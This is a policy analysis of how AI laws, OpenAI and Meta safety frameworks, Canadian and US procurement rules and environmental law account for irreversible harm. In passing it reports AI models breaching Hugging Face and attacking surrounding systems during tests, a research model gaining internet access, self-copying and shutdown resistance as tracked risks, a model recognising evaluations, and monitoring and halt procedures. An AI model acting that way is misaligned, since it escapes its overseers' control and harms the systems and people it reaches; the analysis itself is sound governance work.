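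*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of the reported questions is about whether the victims could undo the damage. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches doesn't depend on that either, so these cases may never test what "irreversible" means.

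*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Several civil-society groups have called for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

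The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned this. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that future incidents may not have to be reported. The Code's signatories have agreed to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. That commitment matters for irreversible harm because a model that copies itself out of a laboratory may be impossible to retrieve, even if its developer never puts it on the market.

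## Do AI companies' safety frameworks separate permanence from likelihood?

Laws on the most capable models leave many decisions to safety frameworks that the developers write. OpenAI considers permanence separately from likelihood when it chooses which dangers to track, but not when it rates a model or decides whether to release it. It also has no separate test for publishing a model's weights, although nobody can take them back afterwards. Meta applies the same standards whether or not it publishes a model's weights.

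### From a possible harm to a release decision

Most frameworks follow a similar decision process. A company chooses the severe harms it will prepare for, such as an attack with an engineered virus. For each harm, it sets capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company applies the safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists another shared feature, a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

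Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses the word "irremediable" in one of its criteria. Under this version, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do about each model. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

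### Choosing which dangers to track

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets all five of these criteria:

- "plausible", meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from advanced AI to a severe harm;
- "measurable", meaning that it can test for capabilities closely tied to that harm;
- "severe", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage;
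- "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021;
- "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or that the harm is then inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

None of these sets a minimum probability. A harm needs a causal path to be plausible, whatever its odds, so at this stage OpenAI can track a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 as readily as one with a chance of 1 in 10.

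The fifth criterion is an either-or, which gives four possible cases:

| | Feasible remedies exist | No feasible remedy exists |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is immediate | Passes | Passes |
| The harm develops slowly | Fails | Passes |

The harm therefore does not have to be permanent. A cyberattack that instantly stopped card payments across a continent and did $300 billion of damage would qualify even if engineers could repair everything within a month.

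OpenAI also uses "irremediable" in an unusual way, to cover harms that are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". The test seems to be whether anyone can step in between the triggering event and the damage, rather than whether anyone can restore what was lost. For example, saboteurs might release a chemical that will take ten years to reach a region's groundwater, and engineers might know how to pump it out before then. The damage would fail the fifth criterion because it is neither immediate nor inevitable, even though the groundwater would be permanently ruined if nobody paid for the pumping.

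On this reading, both halves of the criterion pick out harms that call for safeguards in advance, because people have no time to respond once an immediate or unstoppable harm has begun. This is a sensible way to decide what to prepare for, and it resembles the economists' argument about keeping a choice open, which also depends on whether people can learn something and act on it in time. But because the criterion is about the time available to respond, it can include a harm that people later recover from and exclude one that is permanent.

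For slow harms, OpenAI still treats permanence separately from likelihood in a limited sense. It judges whether a remedy exists without asking how probable the harm is, and that judgment alone can determine whether the company tracks the danger. Whether a remedy exists makes no difference to how it treats immediate harms.

### Permanent harms that fail another criterion

Because a danger must meet all five criteria, a permanent harm can go untracked for reasons unrelated to its permanence. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Version 2 of the framework lists nuclear and radiological capabilities among its "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI explains that much of the relevant expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which makes the danger hard to measure.

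OpenAI also points out that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and special equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. This is a reason to think the danger itself is smaller. The company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests in this area and tests whether they do. Still, the measurability criterion tends to exclude harms for which nobody has good evidence. A company could study such a harm and conclude that it is small, but failing to find a suitable test isn't evidence that the harm is small.

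OpenAI also treats a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources as a Research Category, although the resulting loss of control could be permanent. It considered its account of how the harm would occur too immature for full tracking, but lists promotion to a Tracked Category as a possible response.

AI self-improvement, by contrast, became a Tracked Category in version 2. OpenAI called the risk plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable", because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could be hard to follow and have severe consequences. This is probably the best evidence that the fifth criterion influenced the list, although OpenAI also had separate tests for this capability.

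The same revision dropped persuasion. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed a society-wide response. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that no such response could handle persuasion as powerful as the first version's Critical level described. If the critique is right, extreme persuasion would be irremediable in OpenAI's sense, so the fifth criterion would not justify leaving it out. OpenAI could still reply that the harm was not severe enough under its definition, which counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. That definition might not cover a population's permanent loss of the ability to choose its government.

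### What separates High from Critical

For each danger it tracks, OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new way of causing such harm, with no ready precedent.

In biology, for example, a model is High if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new threat without human involvement. A model moves up a level because the threat is new or because the model can do more of the work alone, even though the deaths a known pathogen causes are as permanent as those from a new one.

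OpenAI comes closest to considering recoverability in its explanation of the Critical level for biology, where it warns that a new pathogen could cause millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards". The warning helps explain why the threshold exists, but the threshold itself describes only what the model can do. OpenAI can rate a model Critical without showing that safeguards are lacking, and a lack of safeguards would not raise a model from High to Critical.

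The level determines what OpenAI must do. For a High model, OpenAI generally requires safeguards against misuse before release and security controls during development. A Critical model needs safeguards even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

In OpenAI's framework, a low estimated chance of disaster does not by itself lower a model's level, as with the capability tiers in the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI also treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find ways to make the model perform better. Both features encourage caution about unlikely disasters, whether or not people could recover from them.

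### Judging the remaining risk

Likelihood matters most at the end of OpenAI's process, when the company evaluates how likely severe harm is in the planned deployment, taking its safeguards into account. The Safety Advisory Group considers the model's capabilities, the harms they could lead to, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

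OpenAI does not say what probability would be low enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another online critique, complains that the framework generally gives no level of assurance for safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment". For example, the advisers could demand stronger evidence for permanent harms than for repairable ones, or accept the same evidence for both, and either decision would be consistent with the text.

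OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. This framework states more clearly what counts when OpenAI assesses residual risk. The company considers "the scale and probability of harm", and the document has no counterpart to the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion.

In a hypothetical case, criminals could use a model to attack a country's land registry in two ways, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year. In the first, the registry has backups, and clerks spend $2 billion restoring it. In the second, the attack also destroys the backups, and the country spends $2 billion settling ownership disputes but never recovers the original records. If the assessor measures scale in dollars, the residual risks are equal. The assessor could count the lost records as additional harm, but OpenAI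 does not require this.

The newer framework is broader in other respects. It covers harms starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the older framework's Critical threshold almost word for word. OpenAI also adds safety margins, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. These precautions respond to uncertainty about the model and don't become stricter when the harm would be permanent.

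OpenAI continues to use both documents. The Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, which may go beyond what the law requires. It is the only one of the two that explicitly refers to irremediable harm, and OpenAI does not present it as its legal framework.

OpenAI acknowledges that it drew on Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* for the five criteria. That framework sought to keep the risk of catastrophic outcomes "within tolerable levels". Meta has since replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, which covers chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* applies the new framework to one of the company's models and concludes that safeguards reduce catastrophic risks to "acceptable levels". Terms such as "tolerable" and "acceptable" allow stricter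 treatment of permanent harms but do not require it.

### The first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply its Critical level for the first time in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

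OpenAI slowed its model development without halting all of it. On 18 August 2026, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that many Astra workloads were still on hold but that some training and evaluations met the new requirements. It had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold while smaller-scale work continued.

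By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model, given suitable tools and access, could find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and build attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance. In the same post, the company judged the safeguards good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier.

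On these facts, it seems arguable but unproven that OpenAI broke its own rule. If the duty to halt began with the formal rating, OpenAI could argue that no halt was due because it had already described new safeguards by then. But OpenAI says it treats a model as over a threshold when it can't rule this out. Under that practice, the duty would have begun on 7 August, and some Astra training continued after that date. OpenAI could reply that its stricter security requirements were the Critical standard the rule called for. The rule requires only that OpenAI specify such a standard, and doesn't set out how detailed it must be or who should check it.

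It is easier to show that OpenAI fell behind its own plans. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still promising it "will evolve" the framework, and two weeks later it rated Astra using version 2's wording. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) uses a stronger word for the change than OpenAI did. By late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was also working on a framework for the safety documents it thinks developers should need before continuing any frontier training of this kind.

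The case for releasing Astra rested on making harm less likely and stopping it quickly. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set, based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but by the rule of three, even 100 runs without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

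OpenAI relied on these results but also added automated monitoring and planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. A staged release like this suits a danger that nobody can yet measure well.

Monitoring limits how long an incident lasts more than it limits the consequences. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm; otherwise, they were expected to pause the work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job. A quick stop protects systems that an attack has not yet reached, but it does not restore a database that a model has already erased.

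None of OpenAI's reasons for the release depended on whether the remaining harms could be repaired. The decision may still have been right, because safeguards that make every severe cyberattack sufficiently unlikely also make permanent ones sufficiently unlikely. But it might be reasonable to require more assurance against an attack that destroys a country's only copy of its land records than against one that closes a port for a week.

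Critical ratings have since become less rare. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards. EconoTimes reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol nevertheless both have Critical ratings for cybersecurity. Critical is the top level, so the scale would not distinguish between two such models even if one could do far more lasting damage than the other.

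### Models that nobody can withdraw

A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop offering it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). This shows that access to a hosted model can end and resume within three weeks, although the order came from the government rather than from Anthropic's safety framework, and it could not undo anything people had already done with the models.

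Nobody can end access to published weights in this way, because other people keep their copies. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (August 2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

The June withdrawal gives that argument some support. Anthropic's customers lost two models because of a government order, whereas people who hold a copy of a model's weights can keep running it. Permanence is therefore both a benefit and a danger of publishing weights. The question for a safety framework is whether the company must be more confident before taking a step it cannot reverse.

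Meta's new framework does not appear to separate permanence from likelihood. In announcing it, Meta said that its standards apply to all its frontier deployments, whether open, closed or available through controlled access. Equal standards prevent Meta from being more lenient with open models, but they don't ensure that it accounts for the greater harm a mistake with an open model could cause.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a company's tests have a 2 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability, and a model with that ability has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of contributing to a disaster. If the company hosts the model and withdraws it after a month, the overall chance of disaster is

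0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

If it publishes the weights and people use them for five years, the chance is

0.02 × (1 − 0.999^60) ≈ 0.0012, or about 1 in 860.

The tests and the monthly danger are the same in both cases, but the published model is about 58 times as likely to contribute to a disaster. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the company notices its mistake. A hosted model could also cause harm in the first month.

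A careful assessor would count all five years, and the difference would then show up as a higher probability without a separate test. An assessor who considered only the period just after release would miss most of that difference. The Frontier Governance Framework does require OpenAI to record foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. The company can act when those conditions arise if it hosts the model, but if it has published the weights, it may be able to do little except warn people.

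Tests can also mislead. Meta reports that Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta found signs that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. This is limited evidence of a problem, but unreliable tests matter more when a developer won't be able to withdraw the model after release.

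OpenAI goes further than equal standards by treating the release of weights as a change that can make its earlier assessments out of date. If it plans to publish a model's weights, it expects evaluators to consider what outsiders could achieve by training the model further. Several of its safeguards would also stop working after publication, because OpenAI can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers or choose who gets a copy, and users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to show that a High model was safe to publish.

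The framework might block such a release, but only because misuse had become more likely, not because the decision was irreversible. If OpenAI estimated the same residual risk for a hosted model and a published one, neither of its frameworks would require more caution about the published one. The newer framework lists a model's "release and distribution strategy" as a factor for OpenAI to consider when choosing safeguards, not as a separate test.

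One developer's irreversible release can also weaken another's safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, reasoning that the world already faces the added risk. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI can restore its old requirements if the rival withdraws a hosted model. But published weights cannot be recalled, so the added risk remains, and so does OpenAI's reason for lowering its requirements.

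## Do government purchasing rules ask whether harm can be undone?

Government rules on AI usually cover both the software a department builds and the software it buys. Canada's rules require officials to state whether the effects of a decision are reversible. However, the answer seems to count for only a few points in a long questionnaire, so a decision with permanent effects can be placed in one of the lower risk levels. US federal rules and the EU's model contract clauses rely on appeals, human oversight and the power to stop a system, and do not classify systems by whether the harm can be undone.

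### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* governs software that federal departments use to make or support decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a work permit. It took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. The software doesn't have to use AI, and the directive can apply even if an official makes the final decision.

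Each system gets one of four impact levels. The table shows the levels, some of the duties that apply at each level under the 2023 version of the directive, and the score bands from the accompanying questionnaire.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects the decisions often have | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible and short-term | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
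| Share of the maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert, or a journal article | At least one expert, or a journal article | At least two experts, or a journal article |
| Must a human make the final decision? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval before use | None | None | The department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

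The directive's levels separate decisions by recoverability, as the first row shows, but also by severity, which runs from "little to no" impact at Level I to "very high" at Level IV. Because each level combines the two, some decisions don't fit any level. For example, if a tool causes an official to disclose one person's old medical appointment, the harm is modest, as at Level II, but irreversible, as at Level IV.

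In practice the descriptions don't decide the level. Departments must apply the duties that follow from their questionnaire score.

### How the points add up

The questionnaire is called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the May 2026 guide, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points fall into six areas:

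| Area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Type of decision | 8 |
| Impact | 52 |
| Data | 55 |

A department adds up its risk points. If it has at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it deducts 15 per cent from the risk total. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

Questions about data can therefore add more points than questions about the decision's effects on people. Suppose a system gets the worst possible answer to every impact question, so that its effects are irreversible, perpetual and very high for rights, health and everything else on the list. It would score 52 points, or 31 per cent, which is only Level II. It would need another 35 of the 117 points available elsewhere to reach Level III and another 77 to reach Level IV, or 100 with the mitigation deduction.

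A system with such grave effects would score some of those points anyway, for instance for using sensitive personal data. But the points would depend on its data and design, so two systems that could do the same permanent harm might differ by a level or two because one drew on more databases.

Reversibility and duration are two separate questions within the impact area. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), also from the Secretariat, lists four answers to each question. Effects can be reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible, and they can be brief, last months, last years or be perpetual.

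In published assessments from the previous version of the questionnaire, "reversible" scores 1 point, "brief" scores 1, and effects lasting months score 2. If the four answers to each question score 1 to 4, the two questions together add 2 to 8 points. That scale is an inference, but it fits the impact area's old maximum of 42 points exactly if full automation also scores 4.

The maximum score for all risk questions was then 126, according to an earlier edition of the guide, also titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Changing a decision from reversible and brief to irreversible and perpetual would have added 6 points, or about 5 per cent of the maximum, while each level spans about 25 per cent. If systems' scores were spread evenly, the change would have moved roughly one system in seven up a level. If the answers still carry the same points, the change now adds under 4 per cent of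 the current maximum of 169.

The mitigation deduction can cancel those 6 points, since it is worth more than that for any system that scores above 40. The deduction also doesn't depend much on whether people can get a mistake corrected. In the old version, having an appeals process earned 2 of the 46 mitigation points, and letting a human override the system earned another 2. A department could score zero on both and still qualify for the deduction by earning points for things like audit trails and consultations. The directive separately requires departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision, even if they don't earn those points.

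### Can a permanent decision get a low level?

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model that sorts old recalculations of unemployment benefits. The model scored 30 of 126 points, which put it in Level I. The two answers on reversibility and duration contributed 2 points, compared with 18 from the questions about data.

A different, hypothetical tool helps officials decide which seriously ill patients may receive an unapproved drug, where a wrong refusal can kill. The table starts from the benefits model's answers and changes them one by one, using the old points and the inferred scale from 1 to 4. "No" answers to the questions about data sources and connected systems are assumed to score zero.

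| Change | Points | Total | Share of 126 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits model as published | | 30 | 24% | I |
| Effects irreversible and perpetual | +6 | 36 | 29% | II |
| Very high effect on health | +3 | 39 | 31% | II |
| Stakes of the decision very high | +4 | 43 | 34% | II |
| One data source, no link to other systems | −8 | 35 | 28% | II |
| Strong mitigation score | −5.25 | 29.75 | 24% | I |

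The permanence of the harm raises the level at first, because the model that sorts benefit claims was close to the boundary. But a simpler data set-up and the mitigation deduction bring the drug tool back to Level I, with a slightly lower score than the benefits model. A real tool of this kind would probably gain points for more sensitive data or vulnerable patients and end up in Level II. Even at Level II, the 2023 directive would not require a human to make the final decision.

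Conversely, a system whose effects were all reversible and brief could reach Level IV if it scored highly enough on everything else.

Canada's scheme gives recoverability a fixed effect on a system's score, which is more than most AI rules do. But changing recoverability alone changes the level only for systems already near a boundary, so it is a listed factor with a small weight.

The Secretariat's earlier guide stated that reversibility and expected duration distinguish the impact levels. The 2026 guide states that the levels "also vary" with reversibility and duration, along with the system's context and data. A consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed the same change for the directive. The new wording describes the levels more accurately but doesn't give permanence any more weight.

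### What departments count as reversible

Officials who run a project answer the questions about it themselves, and they may mean different things when they call an effect reversible.

In the benefits case, the worst outcome the department describes is that the model closes a recalculation as "no change" when the claimant was owed more. Paying the arrears later would make up the loss for most claimants, so "reversible" is a defensible answer. But the department justifies that answer only by saying that the model will shorten the backlog and free officers for more important cases. It doesn't mention how anyone would find and correct a mistake.

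Elsewhere in the assessment, the department promises random spot checks and a manual recalculation for anyone who asks about their file. The recalculation helps only people who suspect a mistake. Level I required a published general explanation of the system but no notice to claimants. Many of them may therefore never have thought to ask, and even a harm that is easy to reverse can be permanent if nobody notices it.

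IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from Canada's immigration department, covers two tools that sort work permit applications. IRCC also chose "reversible", because refused applicants have 90 days to apply again and can go to the Federal Court. A second application may restore the right to work, but not the job or wages lost in the meantime. IRCC partly acknowledged this by answering that effects could last months and sometimes longer.

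IRCC's better argument is that its tools cannot refuse anyone. They can only find an applicant eligible or pass the case to an officer, so their mistakes are more likely to cause a delay than a wrongful refusal. The tools scored 52 points, or 41 per cent, which put them in Level II. If IRCC had called the effects irreversible and perpetual, the score would have risen to 57, or 45 per cent, which is still Level II.

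A third assessment, published in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a social-assistance system that replaces a human decision. This system also received the lowest score for both reversibility and duration. Three assessments are too few to show a pattern, and each answer may be right. But departments have an incentive to choose the lowest score, since a lower impact level means fewer duties.

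Outside experts might catch a department's overly generous answer. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that projects at Levels II to IV must be reviewed. Level I projects are exempt, so a department that wrongly calls an effect reversible may avoid the review that could have exposed the error. Three more points would have been enough to require a review of the benefits model.

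### Harms that are unlikely, and answers nobody knows

None of the impact questions asks for a probability, so the score isn't multiplied by a low probability, as it would be on a risk matrix. A low probability can still affect the answers, though. The old questionnaire asked what a decision's effects "will likely be". If a tool for scheduling food-safety inspections usually causes a week's delay at worst, but very occasionally lets a lethal product through, the likely effect is a short delay, and an official who answered the question as written could leave out the deaths.

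In the 2025 text, the question is instead what effects the decision "could have" on people's rights, health and economic interests. This is an improvement for rare harms because an official can no longer dismiss a serious effect just because it is unlikely. The duration question changed in the same way, from how long effects "will" last to how long they "could" last. But one of its answers is still that the effects are "most likely to be brief", and the reversibility question doesn't specify whether it concerns typical or worst-case effects.

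The 2025 text also drops the question of whether the stakes are very high, and adds one about how badly the system could affect people it wrongly includes or overlooks. The new question might capture the food-safety deaths better than the old one did.

Under the Canadian guide, officials who don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. For reversibility, that presumably means recording an effect as "reversible" when nobody knows whether it is. OpenAI does the opposite with dangerous capabilities when it treats a model as over a threshold because it can't rule this out. The Canadian rule may be harmless for a question about data formats, but for permanent harm it would be better to score an unknown answer as "difficult to reverse" until someone has looked into it.

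### Duties that help people recover

The extra duties that come with a system's level are mostly meant to prevent mistakes or explain decisions. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, which gives someone a chance to stop a harmful error before it takes effect. Departments must also plan how to recover the system if it becomes unavailable. These plans allow benefits to continue after a computer failure, but they don't undo the harm to someone the system wrongly refused.

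The directive requires a department that buys proprietary software to obtain and keep every released version of it, and the government keeps the right to test the software or have outsiders audit it. These rules could help officials reconstruct how an old decision was made, which is often the first step towards correcting it, but they don't oblige the supplier to help repair the consequences.

The 2024 draft went further in a few places. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. Ways to challenge a decision would have to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". At Levels I and II, people would be able to override the system's decisions. These duties would apply to repairable harms, which are probably the great majority of the harms these systems cause. They would help most claimants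 more than a better score for irreversibility would.

It is less clear how well departments follow the rules. Kaye (2024) reports in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the federal police and the agencies responsible for employment, transport and veterans have assessed systems this way, and that the designers have repeatedly revised the process. Under the 2024 draft, a senior official would have to approve a summary of how a system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before the system goes into use.

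### American rules on using and buying AI

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how US agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. M-25-21 defines one class of "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, among other things. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact.

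The definition of "high-impact" sets no minimum probability and doesn't mention how long an effect lasts or whether it can be undone. A system that decides who gets a housing benefit and one that guides treatment in a veterans' hospital can both be high-impact, even though an agency can pay a missed benefit later but can't reverse a patient's death.

The minimum practices for high-impact AI require agencies to test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, seek feedback from users and the public, and offer remedies or appeals. People affected by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Review and appeal suit the housing benefit much better than the hospital, where an appeal would come too late and preventing harm depends mainly on oversight and testing.

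An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't follow these practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer may grant one if following a practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer doesn't have to consider whether harm resulting from the waiver would be permanent. Stopping a system doesn't repair harm it has already caused.

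M-25-22 deals with a different kind of reversibility, that of the purchase itself. It directs agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, for example by making sure they can move their data and models elsewhere. This has some value for safety, since an agency that can switch suppliers is freer to drop a system that turns out to be dangerous. But the agency may already have caused permanent harm by the time it drops the system.

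### Security categories that ignore probability

US agencies also rate their information systems under a much older standard, FIPS 199, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2004. Officials rate the potential effect of losing confidentiality (outsiders see the data), integrity (someone improperly changes the data) and availability (nobody can use the system). Each rating is low, moderate or high, depending on whether the effect would be limited, serious, or severe or catastrophic. Under a companion standard, the highest of the three ratings sets the security requirements for the whole system. FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, uses the same three levels, so the ratings affect which AI services an agency can buy.

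The rating does not depend on probability. If a breach could lead to deaths, the system is rated high even if a successful attack is extremely unlikely. This is a simple form of the severity-first approach, and the strict controls apply before anyone estimates how likely an attack is.

The standard accounts for how long an agency would be unable to carry out its main functions, but not otherwise for whether the loss can be undone. An agency can usually restore a crashed system, and can repair altered records if it has a clean copy, but it can't make leaked files secret again. If officials consider a week-long outage and a permanent leak equally "serious", they rate both moderate.

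FIPS 199 also concerns failures of information security, so its ratings are not designed to reflect the harm done when a model that nobody has hacked wrongly denies benefits to thousands of people. The standard's main lesson for AI tiers is that a government can run a large classification scheme for two decades without estimating probabilities.

### The EU's model contract clauses

Public bodies in the EU can use voluntary model clauses in their contracts when they buy AI. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated the clauses in March 2025. The full version covers systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, and a light version covers other systems.

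The choice between the two versions follows the AI Act's classification, so whether a harm is permanent affects the choice no more than it affects the classification. In the full version, the supplier promises to meet many of the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The supplier must reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level, but the clauses don't set a stricter level for harm that can't be undone.

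A contract can nevertheless set out what recovery requires for one particular system, which a general law can't easily do. A city that buys software to manage its property records could require the supplier to keep daily backups that the software can't access, restore any altered entry within two days, and pay for the work. The city would have to write those terms itself. It would also have to identify, before signing, which records it could never replace, because the supplier can't restore them once every copy is lost.

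## How do environmental, chemical and medical rules encode irreversibility?

Regulators outside AI have accounted for permanent harm in their rules for more than fifty years. Environmental laws mostly list reversibility as one factor for an authority to consider, which may change what the authority writes more than what it decides. Chemical and medical rules more often use reversibility to separate classes of harm, so a permanent injury leads to a stricter label or review than a temporary one. US product recall classes also draw this distinction, but they put medically reversible harm in the same class as a remote chance of death.

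### Which projects need an environmental assessment?

The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires EU countries to assess the environmental effects of certain projects before allowing them. Some large projects always need an assessment, including nuclear power stations and dams that hold back more than 10 million cubic metres of water. For a second list of projects, which includes wind farms, fish farms and smaller quarries, each country decides whether an assessment is necessary, case by case or by setting thresholds.

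Whoever makes that choice must take account of the criteria in Annex III, eight of which describe the impact. One is "the probability of the impact", and the next is "the expected onset, duration, frequency and reversibility of the impact". The decision-maker doesn't have to multiply these together, so a low probability doesn't automatically reduce the importance of permanence. But neither criterion has a set weight. If two dredging projects are alike except that one clouds a bay for a summer and the other permanently destroys its seagrass, an authority could require an assessment for both, for neither, or only for the second.

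The environmental rules list reversibility as a factor, as the AI Act does. The environmental version is more useful because officials can use it to distinguish lasting harms from passing ones, whereas the AI Act treats every harm to health, safety or rights as hard to reverse.

Officials normally have 90 days to decide whether to require an assessment, and they must publish their main reasons with reference to the relevant criteria either way. If they exempt the seagrass project from assessment without mentioning that the loss is permanent, opponents can contest that specific omission.

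Thresholds can weaken this protection, since a country may exempt projects below a certain size from individual examination. Officials then consider permanence only when they set the threshold, so a small quarry could destroy the last colony of a rare plant without anyone assessing the quarry first. The EU's Court of Justice limited the problem in 1999, when it ruled against Ireland for setting thresholds by size alone and ignoring where projects were.

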